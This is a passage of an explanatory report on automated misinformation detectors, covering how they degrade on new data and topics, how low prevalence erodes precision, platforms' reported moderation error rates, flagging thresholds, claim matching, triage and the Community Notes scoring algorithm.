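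Qwen's steady 0.77 is unsurprising, because it had no task-specific training data to shift away from and the four tests gave it almost the same questions. Qwen did much better than DeBERTa on unfamiliar data, which is the meaningful comparison. But the texts date from 2007 to 2021, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included many of the stories and their fact-checks. Dell'Oglio and colleagues say that they can't rule this out. Qwen was also close to chance on some collections, scoring 0.48 on articles about the Syrian war and 0.58 on fake news versus satire.

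### Two years of COVID-19 tweets

Suprem and colleagues tested how detectors perform over time on a single subject, using tweets about the pandemic collected from Twitter's 1% sample from January 2020. They sorted the tweets into 25 monthly batches, trained several detectors on the first three months, and tested them on each later month.

Accuracy fell over the months, and most of the BERT-based detectors moved closer to random guessing. Two others, which also used information such as share counts or the number of swear words, declined more slowly but eventually fell to the same level. In a separate test on eleven public datasets, the same kinds of detector averaged 84% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on, 54% on the other datasets, and 58% on other datasets with similar content.

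The decline may partly come from how the tweets were labelled. People can't label a billion tweets, so most labels came from a group of other detectors trained on existing COVID-19 datasets. Those detectors should become less accurate over time too, and if they did, some of the errors measured in later months were errors in the labels. Suprem and colleagues also had people label 400 tweets a month, which would give a more reliable test, but the published curves use the machine-labelled batches.

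This result is consistent with the COVID-19 result from misinfo-general. A new conspiracy theory about 5G masts changes which tweets are false, so a detector that classifies tweets needs information about it, but the theory doesn't make an unreliable website any more or less reliable.

### Do standards of misinformation move as well?

Adrian Yee, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argues in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* that people judge misinformation relative to the "informational preferences" of their community, roughly what its members expect of good information. Those standards change, so a model that fits this year's judgements will fit next year's less well, however good its data.

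Yee considers three responses to changing standards. He argues that larger fixed training sets are inadequate because they only record past standards in more detail, and that social engineering, which presumably means shaping people's standards to suit the model, is unethical. The third response is dynamic sampling, or continually collecting new judgements, but he expects little from it because values are hard to turn into code that keeps up with them. A model trained this way predicts what a community would call misinformation, much as a film recommender predicts what its users would enjoy. His earlier paper, *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, concludes that these models need more democratic tests of whether they measure the right thing.

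One objection to dynamic sampling is that whether a claim is false doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An article published by the Pulitzer Center mentions a broad definition of misinformation as any false information. On that definition, a community that comes to believe vaccines contain microchips is wrong, and a detector that followed its changing standards would become wrong too. Dynamic sampling doesn't prevent this, since it treats the latest judgements as correct.

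Yee's argument is stronger for content that is misleading but not false. People do revise their standards for deciding whether a true statistic leaves out too much, or whether evidence is strong enough to call a rumour false. Fact-checkers agreed closely on whether Donald Trump's statements were true, but only moderately on how deceptive they were. How common misinformation is also depends on how it is defined. Jon Roozenbeek of King's College London says in the same article that if misinformation means only fabricated news, "you don't really see it very much" in what Americans read and watch.

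The argument seems right about part of the task but too sweeping about the rest. Nobody has measured how large each part is. To do that, comparable people would have to judge the same articles again every few years, and misinfo-general can't be used for this because its ratings are fixed.

### What the remedies gained

The easiest remedy is more varied training data. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their test on new publishers after cutting the training set to the most prolific publisher for each type of rating. The training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles, but the fall in MCC on unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5. The fall shrank as they added a second and third publisher. The variety of publishers therefore matters more than the number of articles, which is a reason to avoid datasets like ISOT that take all their true articles from one source.

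Varied training data helps less when the new material differs in several ways at once. Training on nine datasets instead of one raised DeBERTa's median F1 on the unseen dataset from 0.535 to only 0.60. When Suprem and colleagues added eleven public datasets to their first three months of tweets, the detectors did slightly worse.

A few labelled examples from the new domain help far more. On the Notre-Dame collection, DeBERTa scored 0.47 after training on all the other datasets in full, and 0.89 after training on 200 items from each dataset, including Notre-Dame. Some of that gain must come from learning each collection's shortcuts, because 200 items were also enough for a score of 0.98 on ISOT. In the first days of a rumour, before fact-checkers have checked it, there may be no labelled examples.

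Suprem and colleagues tried retraining detectors on two schedules. Detectors updated every month soon approached random guessing, because each update overwrote weights they still needed, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Detectors updated every two months also declined, but by less. Labelling the new data also takes a lot of work. To get 400 tweets a month on which five annotators all agreed, the team planned to label 500, which requires 2,500 judgements a month for one subject.

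Some engineers retrain only when a monitoring program called a drift detector signals that the data have changed. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that such alarms are weak evidence. The program compares data from two periods, and whether it detects a change depends on where those periods begin and end. The effect of retraining also depends on the dates the new training set covers. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was right, since a misinformation detector can improve simply by learning from more recent data.

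Other researchers train detectors to transfer. MERMAID contains several small networks, or "experts", and a gate that weights each expert based on the text, so it doesn't need to be told the subject in advance. Trained on nine datasets, it beat DeBERTa on eight of the ten unseen ones, though its median score was only 0.645. When it was trained on 200 items from each dataset, the gate sent almost everything to the same expert and MERMAID did worse than DeBERTa. MERMAID therefore needs large and varied training data, which a new subject doesn't have. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) presents a different design, which uses the date of each training article and is meant for news published after the training period. That goal at least matches how a platform would use the detector.

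Large language models avoid the problem of narrow training data because they are trained on a very wide range of text. On a sample of 28,000 misinfo-general articles, a DeepSeek reasoning model had an MCC of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for DeBERTa trained on the benchmark. The DeepSeek model's written reasoning often referred to publishers and quoted people whose reputations were covered in its training data, but that data won't cover an outlet that opened last month. Model size also matters, as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an MCC of only 0.25 on the full collection.

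Retrieval replaces a model's stored knowledge with documents that people can update without retraining it. This addresses facts that go out of date. For example, a search in December 2020 would have found the news that Britain had a vaccine. But the search has to find the right document, which may not exist yet for a new rumour. Retrieval also doesn't resolve disagreement over whether an accurate statement is misleading. Neither misinfo-general nor the comparison by Dell'Oglio and colleagues includes a system that searches for evidence, so neither measures how much of the lost accuracy retrieval would recover.

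## What happens at scale, when most posts are true

A detector could keep the error rates it had in testing and still be less useful on a platform than its test results suggest. Test sets often contain about as many false items as true ones, but most posts on a platform are true. The rarer misinformation is, the larger the share of flagged posts that are true.

### From a balanced test to a real stream

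Call the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N posts, Nπ are false and the detector flags Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) are true, and it wrongly flags N(1 − π)f. Precision is the share of flags that are right:

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The example detector from the start of the report has a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 10%, and a precision of 88.9% on a balanced test. The table shows how it would perform on 100,000 posts, 1% of them false, at this threshold and at a much stricter one, where recall is 40% and the false positive rate is 0.1%.

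| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 800 | 400 |
| False posts missed | 200 | 600 |
| True posts flagged | 9,900 | 99 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 99.3% |

At the original threshold, more than nine flags in ten are wrong. At the stricter threshold, four flags in five are right, but the program misses 600 of the 1,000 false posts. Accuracy hardly helps in choosing between the thresholds, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

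At 100 million posts a day, the original threshold would flag 10.7 million posts daily, 9.9 million of them true. That is over a thousand times as many items as AFP's whole fact-checking team published in 2021. The stricter threshold would wrongly flag 99,000 posts a day and miss 600,000 false ones.

The same formula works for any rare event. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that precision falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer, unless the false positive rate falls too. For example, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a filter that wrongly flags only 0.82% of legitimate text messages and has a precision of 86% when 5% of messages are spam. Those figures imply that it catches nearly 99% of spam, but its precision would drop to about 55% if only 1% of messages were spam. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares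 detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector used alone would have a precision of 57%. An ensemble of several detectors would have a precision of only 13%, because its false positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

Misinformation researchers seldom report what share of a detector's flags would be correct when most posts are true. *FakeZero* (2025) describes a browser extension that flags posts on Facebook and X as the user scrolls. Its accuracy of 97.4% was measured on a fixed collection of 239,000 posts, not on live feeds. If the extension makes mistakes equally often on true and false posts, only about 27% of its flags would be correct on a feed with 1% misinformation.

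Most test sets are also too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If a detector wrongly flags none of n true items, its real rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 true items without a mistake. LIAR's test set has 1,283 statements, true and false combined.

### How much of a feed is misinformation

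The 1% is an assumption, and measured figures vary widely with what researchers count and where they look. The largest recent effort is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The team collected about 3.3 million posts, mostly by searching for keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Professional fact-checkers then judged 500 posts per platform and country. A post's chance of being sampled was proportional to its views, so the results reflect what people see more than what they post.

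Misinformation made up about 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. The sample covered only posts on contested subjects, and the team used a language model to discard entertainment, sport and gossip. Half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misleading posts, such as "climate scam". If posts on contested subjects made up a tenth of what people see on TikTok, and the rest contained no misinformation, about 2.5% of what they see would be misinformation.

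With about 2,000 posts per platform, chance alone would put a margin of roughly 1.6 points on Facebook's 15%. But Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, analysed the project's earlier data from spring 2025 and found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than the sampling did. They also note that misinformation is typically a small fraction of all online content.

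A narrow definition gives much lower figures, even on a platform known for rumours. Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, counted election rumours on Truth Social, the network that Donald Trump's company runs, around the 2024 US election. They included only posts that contradicted facts listed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. These made up 0.66% of 14.9 million posts and reposts. Most were reposts, and only 0.08% of original posts were rumours.

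The table gives the example detector's precision across this range.

| Prevalence | Recall 80%, false positive rate 10% | Recall 40%, false positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 28.6% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 80.2% |
| 10% | 47.1% | 97.8% |
| 25% | 72.7% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 99.8% |

A platform could therefore get tolerable results from a mediocre detector on posts about vaccines, where misinformation is common, but the same detector would be useless on everything people post. Filtering the posts first, as Science Feedback did with keywords, raises precision without improving the detector, but misses any misinformation that doesn't contain the keywords.

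### Detectors on real streams

Casanova and Alvarez's study is one of the few to run a detector on most of what a large group of users posted. A small trained classifier and a keyword list first filtered the posts, passing on 6.8%. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each remaining post repeated any of a list of rumours, and answered a follow-up question about whether it was certain. To check the results, a trained annotator read 250 flagged posts and 250 unflagged ones.

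The annotator rejected 27 of the 250 flagged posts, so precision was 89.2%. Casanova and Alvarez call the rejected 10.8% the false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong. The actual false positive rate is roughly 0.07%, or about 10,700 wrong flags among some 14.8 million other posts. This is close to the example detector's stricter threshold and explains how the system stays precise on such a rare target. The task was also easier than judging new claims, because the system only had to match posts to a list of known rumours.

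They also report a recall of 100%, because none of the 250 unflagged posts they sampled contained a rumour. That sample is much too small to support the figure, since up to about 1.2% of all unflagged posts, or some 176,000, could still be rumours. The system correctly found about 88,000 rumours, so its recall could be as low as a third.

The same problem affects any measurement of recall on a stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines the labels that the social network Bluesky attaches to harmful posts, such as threats or pornography. Annotators agreed with the labels on 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts, and on 90.3% of those that Bluesky had labelled automatically. Precision can be measured by checking only labelled posts, but recall requires a random sample of the whole stream. If 1% of posts are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful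 ones. A system that caught eight of those ten could have a true recall between 44% and 97%.

### What platforms report about their own errors

The European Commission explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The figures are for every kind of rule-breaking, not only misinformation.

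Accuracy, precision and recall together imply how common violations were in the material a platform graded, provided that all three describe the same material. Wrong verdicts are either missed violations or wrong flags, so the share of violating items is

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

The table's last column comes from applying this formula to each platform's overall figures.

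| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
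| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

The platforms evidently didn't measure the same thing. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which nearly all items broke the rules, as would happen if it mainly graded content that its systems or users had already flagged. Its recall of 94% would then be weak evidence of how much violating content stays up unnoticed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of items, so it may have averaged over countries or defined accuracy differently. YouTube's recall, taken literally, means its automated systems caught about one violating item in 670. Its accuracy is still 98.9%, the same as a program that flagged nothing would score.

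It is also unclear which decisions the figures cover. Besides these summaries, platforms must send the Commission a record of each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked almost none of its decisions as automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but recorded no individual decisions as fully automated. The law requires platforms to report error rates for each of the 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did so.

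In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer errors. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. Two million removals a day would mean 200,000 to 400,000 daily mistakes.

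Precision has been higher since then. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. These figures are lower than the 96% and 97% in the EU reports, probably because they cover both human and automated decisions worldwide. Large swings are still possible, as Meta disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled its wrong removals.

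Meta produces these figures itself by having reviewers label a sample of removed items against its own policies, sometimes with a third person to settle disagreements (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). A change of policy therefore changes what counts as a mistake. The digital-rights organisation SMEX (2025) argued that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what was happening on its platforms, because the January changes had altered how it assessed and reported violations such as hate speech.

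Appeals offer a partial check on such figures. Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform admits a mistake whenever it reverses a removal on the original evidence. The number of wrong removals is therefore at least the number of these reversals, however few users appeal. In their invented example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3% but reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. The check cannot show that a platform did well, because users may never appeal most of its mistakes. It also needs a target fixed in advance, which the EU law doesn't require, and the law leaves "accuracy" undefined.

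*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions, or nearly 50 million. That rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

### When a score justifies action

Suppose a detector gives a post probability p of being false. Flagging it does harm only if the post is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a wrong flag. Leaving it alone does harm only if the post is false, with an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

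p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cut-off probability for flagging a post as false is 50% if a wrong flag does as much harm as a miss, and 90% if it does nine times as much.

The costs depend on what happens to a flagged post. Removing a true post silences someone, while demoting it (showing it to fewer people) or attaching a warning label does less damage. The milder actions also prevent less harm when the post is false, and C_FN should count only the harm the action would have prevented. The units in this table are invented.

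| Action | Harm prevented if the post is false | Harm done if the post is true | Better than nothing above | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 2 | 40% | 40% to 70% |
| Demotion | 6 | 9 | 60% | 70% to 95% |
| Removal | 10 | 90 | 90% | above 95% |

The last column differs from the one before it because a platform has to compare the actions with each other as well as with doing nothing. At 92%, removing the post is better than leaving it alone but worse than demoting it, because demotion prevents more than half of the harm at a tenth of the risk.

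In the 100,000-post example, an average flag at the stricter threshold is 80% likely to be right, which, given the harms assumed here, would justify demotion but not removal. An average flag at the original threshold is 7.5% likely to be right and wouldn't justify even a label. The original threshold catches 400 more false posts and wrongly flags 9,801 more true ones, so it is better only if missing a false post does more than about 24 times the harm of wrongly flagging a true one. That may be the case for some falsehoods, such as a fake cure that leads people to stop taking insulin. Meta's January 2025 policy follows similar reasoning, since it kept proactive enforcement for illegal and severe violations and relied more on user reports for the rest.

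The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 90% of the posts it scores at 90% are false. A detector trained on equal numbers of true and false items learns probabilities that assume half of all posts are false. Multiplying its odds by the real ratio of false to true posts corrects them. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With one false post for every 99 true ones, the odds become 9 to 99, or a probability of 8%. A post would need a score of 99.9% to have a 90% probability of being false.

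That correction assumes that only prevalence has changed, and prevalence keeps changing. On Truth Social, election rumours climbed to between 4,000 and 6,000 posts a day around election day, so the same score implied a different probability of misinformation in that fortnight than a month earlier. New topics cause a worse problem, because the scores stop tracking whether posts are true. Singh and Goyal's small language models stayed just as confident when sensational rewriting made them much less accurate, and adjusting for prevalence would not have fixed that.

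Scores from newer language models aren't reliable probabilities either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini on 200 posts that people had judged, 109 false and 91 true. The model's scores for how misleading each post was averaged higher for the false posts (0.87) than for the true ones (0.58). But the average over all 200 was 0.74, while only 54.5% of the posts were false. A platform that treated the scores as probabilities would therefore act far too often. The researchers treat the score only as a proxy.

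### Leaving some posts undecided

A detector can abstain when its confidence is low, and the platform can leave those posts alone or send them to human reviewers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse to answer, based on how harmful a mistake and a refusal would each be.

An abstaining detector has a coverage, the share of items it decides, and a selective risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific claims, moves the confidence cut-off from 0 to 1 and records both at each step to produce a risk–coverage curve. If the confidence scores are useful, selective risk falls as coverage falls. The table shows a hypothetical detector of this kind, which is right on 850 of 1,000 claims when it decides them all.

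| Claims decided, most confident first | Right | Accuracy on decided claims | Accuracy on the last 200 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 198 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 400 | 390 | 97.5% | 96% |
| 600 | 570 | 95.0% | 90% |
| 800 | 724 | 90.5% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 85.0% | 63% |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that sets when a detector should abstain, based on how much errors matter. If the required accuracy is τ, each right answer earns 1 − τ points, each wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. With τ at 0.8, a detector that decides 600 claims and gets 570 right scores 570 × 0.2 − 30 × 0.8 = 90 points. If deciding another 200 lowers its score to 84, its average accuracy on all 800 is still above 80%, but its accuracy on the last 200 is below 80%, so it should abstain on those.

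Such curves can make a detector look better than it is on a real stream of posts. If 99% of posts are true, a program that confidently calls every post true has full coverage and a risk of 1%, but finds no misinformation. The curve is informative only if researchers draw it for the posts the detector calls false, or report precision and recall at each level of coverage.

### What wrong and missing labels do to readers

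A wrong verdict annoys the flagged author and may also mislead readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Participants saw either no fact-checks, fact-checks by people or verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. Half of them said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

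ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its verdicts didn't significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, so showing readers an "unsure" verdict can do harm that showing no verdict might avoid.

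Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. Most of that came from belief in the true headlines, which rose 15.6 points, while belief in the false ones barely changed. A detector that only flags falsehoods can't raise belief in true headlines this way, because it never confirms them. ChatGPT could have done so, but it confirmed only three true headlines.

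ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, and newer models would make fewer of these mistakes. The effect of its "unsure" answers was measured on only two headlines. The results are more useful as evidence that readers act on a model's verdict even when it is wrong. Because the headlines were evenly split between true and false, the results don't show how often this would happen when most posts are true. A model that wrongly called a fifth of true posts false would mislabel 19,800 of the 99,000 true posts in the example stream, and correctly label at most 1,000 false ones.

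Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers apparently assume that someone has checked the rest. Allen and colleagues cite this as a danger of professional fact-checking, which can't keep up with the volume of posts.

How much this matters depends on recall. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false post by x points and the lack of one raises it by y. At the stricter threshold, 400 false posts have labels and 600 don't, so labelling reduces overall belief in false posts only if 400x is more than 600y, meaning the label's effect must be more than 1.5 times the implied truth effect. At the original threshold, 800 false posts have labels and the condition is much easier to meet, but 9,900 true posts are also labelled. The lack of a label would also raise belief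 in some true posts, which is a benefit.

Flagging as little as possible would still be a mistake, because missed posts keep circulating. On Truth Social, the share of users who had reposted a rumour rose with the number of times they had seen it. Casanova and Alvarez read this as evidence that repetition makes a rumour more convincing. But that share is cumulative, so it would rise even if every exposure had the same small chance of prompting a repost. Either way, each further exposure brings more reposts, so a detector that misses a rumour on its first day lets more than one post through.

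In the first quarter after Meta loosened its enforcement policy, it said it had halved its mistakes, and it removed less content overall. Violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook over the same period, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Those figures don't cover misinformation, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the looser enforcement caused the rise.

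## Dividing the work between machines, crowds and fact-checkers

A platform that can't rely on a detector alone can still use software to help people review more posts. Software can copy a fact-checker's verdict onto repeats of the same claim, sort posts into a queue for checking, or draft a correction that people accept or reject.

### One verdict, many copies

Claim matching applies one human verdict to many posts that repeat a claim. After a fact-checker has rated the claim, a program typically converts each new post into an embedding and picks out the posts whose embeddings are closest to the claim's. A second model may then check whether each of these posts makes the same claim. Posts that pass get the fact-checker's label without anyone reading them.

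Meta attached fact-checking labels to 49.34 million items in the EU in 2025. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares this with the roughly 50,000 Community Notes that Meta's users in the United States produced in a year and a half. He argues that the most likely reason for the gap is matching, which extends a label to copies of a post. A Community Note belongs to a single post, so every copy needs its own note and raters. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of matching, because it counts a label on a copy that ten people saw the same as a note on a viral post. The EU is also a bigger market, though that alone can't explain a ratio of nearly a thousand to one.

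Matching goes wrong when a post resembles a fact-checked claim without making it, or makes the claim in different words. Suppose a fact-checker has rated "Boiled lemon water cures malaria" false. The posts in this table are invented.

| New post | Should it get the label? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Lemon water, boiled, gets rid of malaria" | Yes | Labelled |
| "The citrus trick saw off my uncle's fever in Lagos" | Probably | Missed, because it shares few words with the claim |
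| "Boiled lemon water eases a sore throat" | No | Labelled if the matching is loose |
| "'Boiled lemon water cures malaria.' It doesn't. See a doctor." | No | Labelled, because it contains the whole claim |

Posts that quote a claim to debunk it are the hardest case, because their wording may match the claim most closely. Suppose 10,000 posts contain a checked claim and 1,000 of them quote it to refute it. Labelling every post would give a precision of 90%, but all 1,000 refutations would be wrongly labelled. A second model might recognise 80% of the refutations and mistake 5% of the genuine repeats for refutations. The platform would then label 8,550 repeats and 200 refutations, a precision of 97.7%. But refutations may become more common after the fact-check is published. If they make up half of the 10,000 posts, the same model would leave 1,000 of them labelled and precision would fall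 to about 83%.

In the comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact, the matching software paired different claims in at least 57 of 749 cases (7.6%). The true share is probably higher, because the researchers read only the pairs whose ratings differed.

A fact-checker's mistake also reaches every copy, and undoing it can take a long time. According to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, Meta demoted over 7.2 million Facebook posts in the European Economic Area as likely misinformation, by matching or otherwise. Users appealed against more than 120,000 of the demotions, and Meta restored 11,823 posts, about a tenth of those appealed. The median appeal took around 130 hours in most countries. In Italy it took 1,551 hours, or about nine weeks, by which time few people would still be looking at the post.

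### Which posts to check first

In triage, software only orders the queue, and people make every verdict. A simple priority score multiplies the probability that a post is misinformation by the number of people who will see it and the harm it would do to each of them. The figures below are invented, with severity of harm on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Post | Probability | Further views expected | Severity | Score |
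|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure that tells diabetics to stop taking insulin | 0.30 | 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 |
| Invented quotation from a minister | 0.80 | 100,000 | 3 | 240,000 |
| Doctored photo of a footballer | 0.95 | 200,000 | 1 | 190,000 |
| Wrong polling date in a local group | 0.90 | 5,000 | 8 | 36,000 |

The score puts the insulin post first because the damage would be so great if it were false, even though it is probably true or harmless. Sorting by probability alone would put that post last and the post about the footballer first.

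Only views that a check can still affect should count. If checking the insulin post takes a day, and the post gets 80% of its remaining views in that time, its score falls to 60,000 and it drops to third place. The time each check takes matters too. Checking the minister's quotation would take six hours and yield 40,000 points an hour, while checking a photo that takes one hour would yield 190,000.

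A wrong flag does less harm when it sends a post to a review queue than when it limits the post directly, because it wastes a reviewer's time instead of shrinking the author's audience. But wrong flags can still overwhelm reviewers. At two minutes a post, reviewers would need 357 hours to check the 10,700 posts that the example detector flagged at its original threshold, and under 17 hours to check the 499 it flagged at the stricter threshold.

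Deciding how serious a piece of misinformation is requires a value judgement that no training set can supply, and fact-checkers insist on making it themselves. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) told Meta's Oversight Board that Meta may offer its fact-checking partners tools such as a queue of reported posts, but that the partners choose what to check.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI program that drafts notes for Community Notes on X. It takes posts from feeds that X compiles from users' requests for a note and from replies, such as those asking Grok whether a post is true. A model then triages the posts by estimating each one's chance of getting a Helpful note, using its content, its author's record and how many people are sharing it. The triage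 has no term for how much harm a post could do.

The widest feed held 682,889 posts in four weeks of June 2026, and the model kept 17.1% of them. Before this filter, the feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful. The filter cut that share to 55.8%, losing about a quarter of such posts in the feed. Because Helpful notes need approval from both sides, a dangerous falsehood that splits readers by party may also rank below a harmless one that everybody recognises.

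### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Anyone enrolled as a contributor can rate a note as Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, run the scoring algorithm on the full public record. It models each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

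The baseline is the same for all ratings. The rater term is high for people who call most notes Helpful, so their approval adds little to a note's score. The product at the end is large and positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term reflects approval that the other three parts don't explain. X shows a note to everyone when its note term is high enough.

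The algorithm receives no information about raters' politics. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones, a method called matrix factorisation. People who regularly disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. In practice, the scale runs from left (negative) to right (positive), according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

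Suppose two notes have ten ratings each, the baseline is 0.4, the rater terms are zero, and every rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share Helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 80% | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |

For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for raters on the right and 0 for those on the left. It adds a baseline of 0.4 and a note term of 0.1, then adds 0.5 for viewpoint on the right and subtracts 0.5 on the left. For Note B, it has to predict 0.8 on both sides, which is the same baseline plus a note term of 0.4, with a viewpoint term of 0. A simple vote would treat the two notes alike, but a cut-off of 0.3 on the note term would show only Note B.

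The algorithm also applies a fixed penalty that pulls every note term towards zero, with the largest effect on notes with few ratings. Suppose the penalty has the same effect as five extra raters who find the note average. Note B's term then falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 10/15, or 0.27, and X would not show it yet. With the same level of approval, the term would reach 0.3 after 15 ratings and 0.36 after 40. Miller and colleagues report that a real note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful, and that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision have fewer than that.

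A high note term is evidence of broad approval, not of truth. Note A could be accurate and still stay hidden because one side dislikes it, which Mündges calls a veto for partisans. A mistaken note can be shown if neither side notices the error.

### How accurate, fast and common notes are

Studies give conflicting impressions of how accurate notes are. Matthew Allen and others (2024), cited by Miller and colleagues, examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which also concerns health, automated checks disagreed with Helpful ratings 11.7% of the time on whether the note was relevant and 14.0% of the time on whether it was correct. Some of the disagreements may be the program's own errors, so 14.0% is not an error rate for notes. Good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so accuracy may be lower than 97% for notes on disputed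 remarks in campaign speeches.

Raters seem to prefer tidy rebuttals. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that when claims were harder to check, raters more often marked down the leading note for missing key points, but were no more likely to call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. Hard claims are therefore less likely to get a visible note, even when the proposed note is sound.

Estimates of speed also differ. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers with a stake in the matter, puts the average wait for a note on X at 14 days. De and colleagues write that notes appear faster than professional fact-checks, which had a median delay of four days in Wack and colleagues' study of election rumours. The claims about notes can both be true, because a few notes that take months would raise the average without moving the median.

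The later a note arrives, the less good it can do. Slaughter and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached. If a note arrived when 79% of the posts spreading a rumour were already out, as the average fact-check did in the election study, a 46% cut in the rest would prevent about 10% of the total. If it arrived after 35% of the posts, the same cut would prevent about 30%. Readers may also not see notes at all. The British think tank Demos found them largely invisible during the summer 2024 riots in the United Kingdom, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

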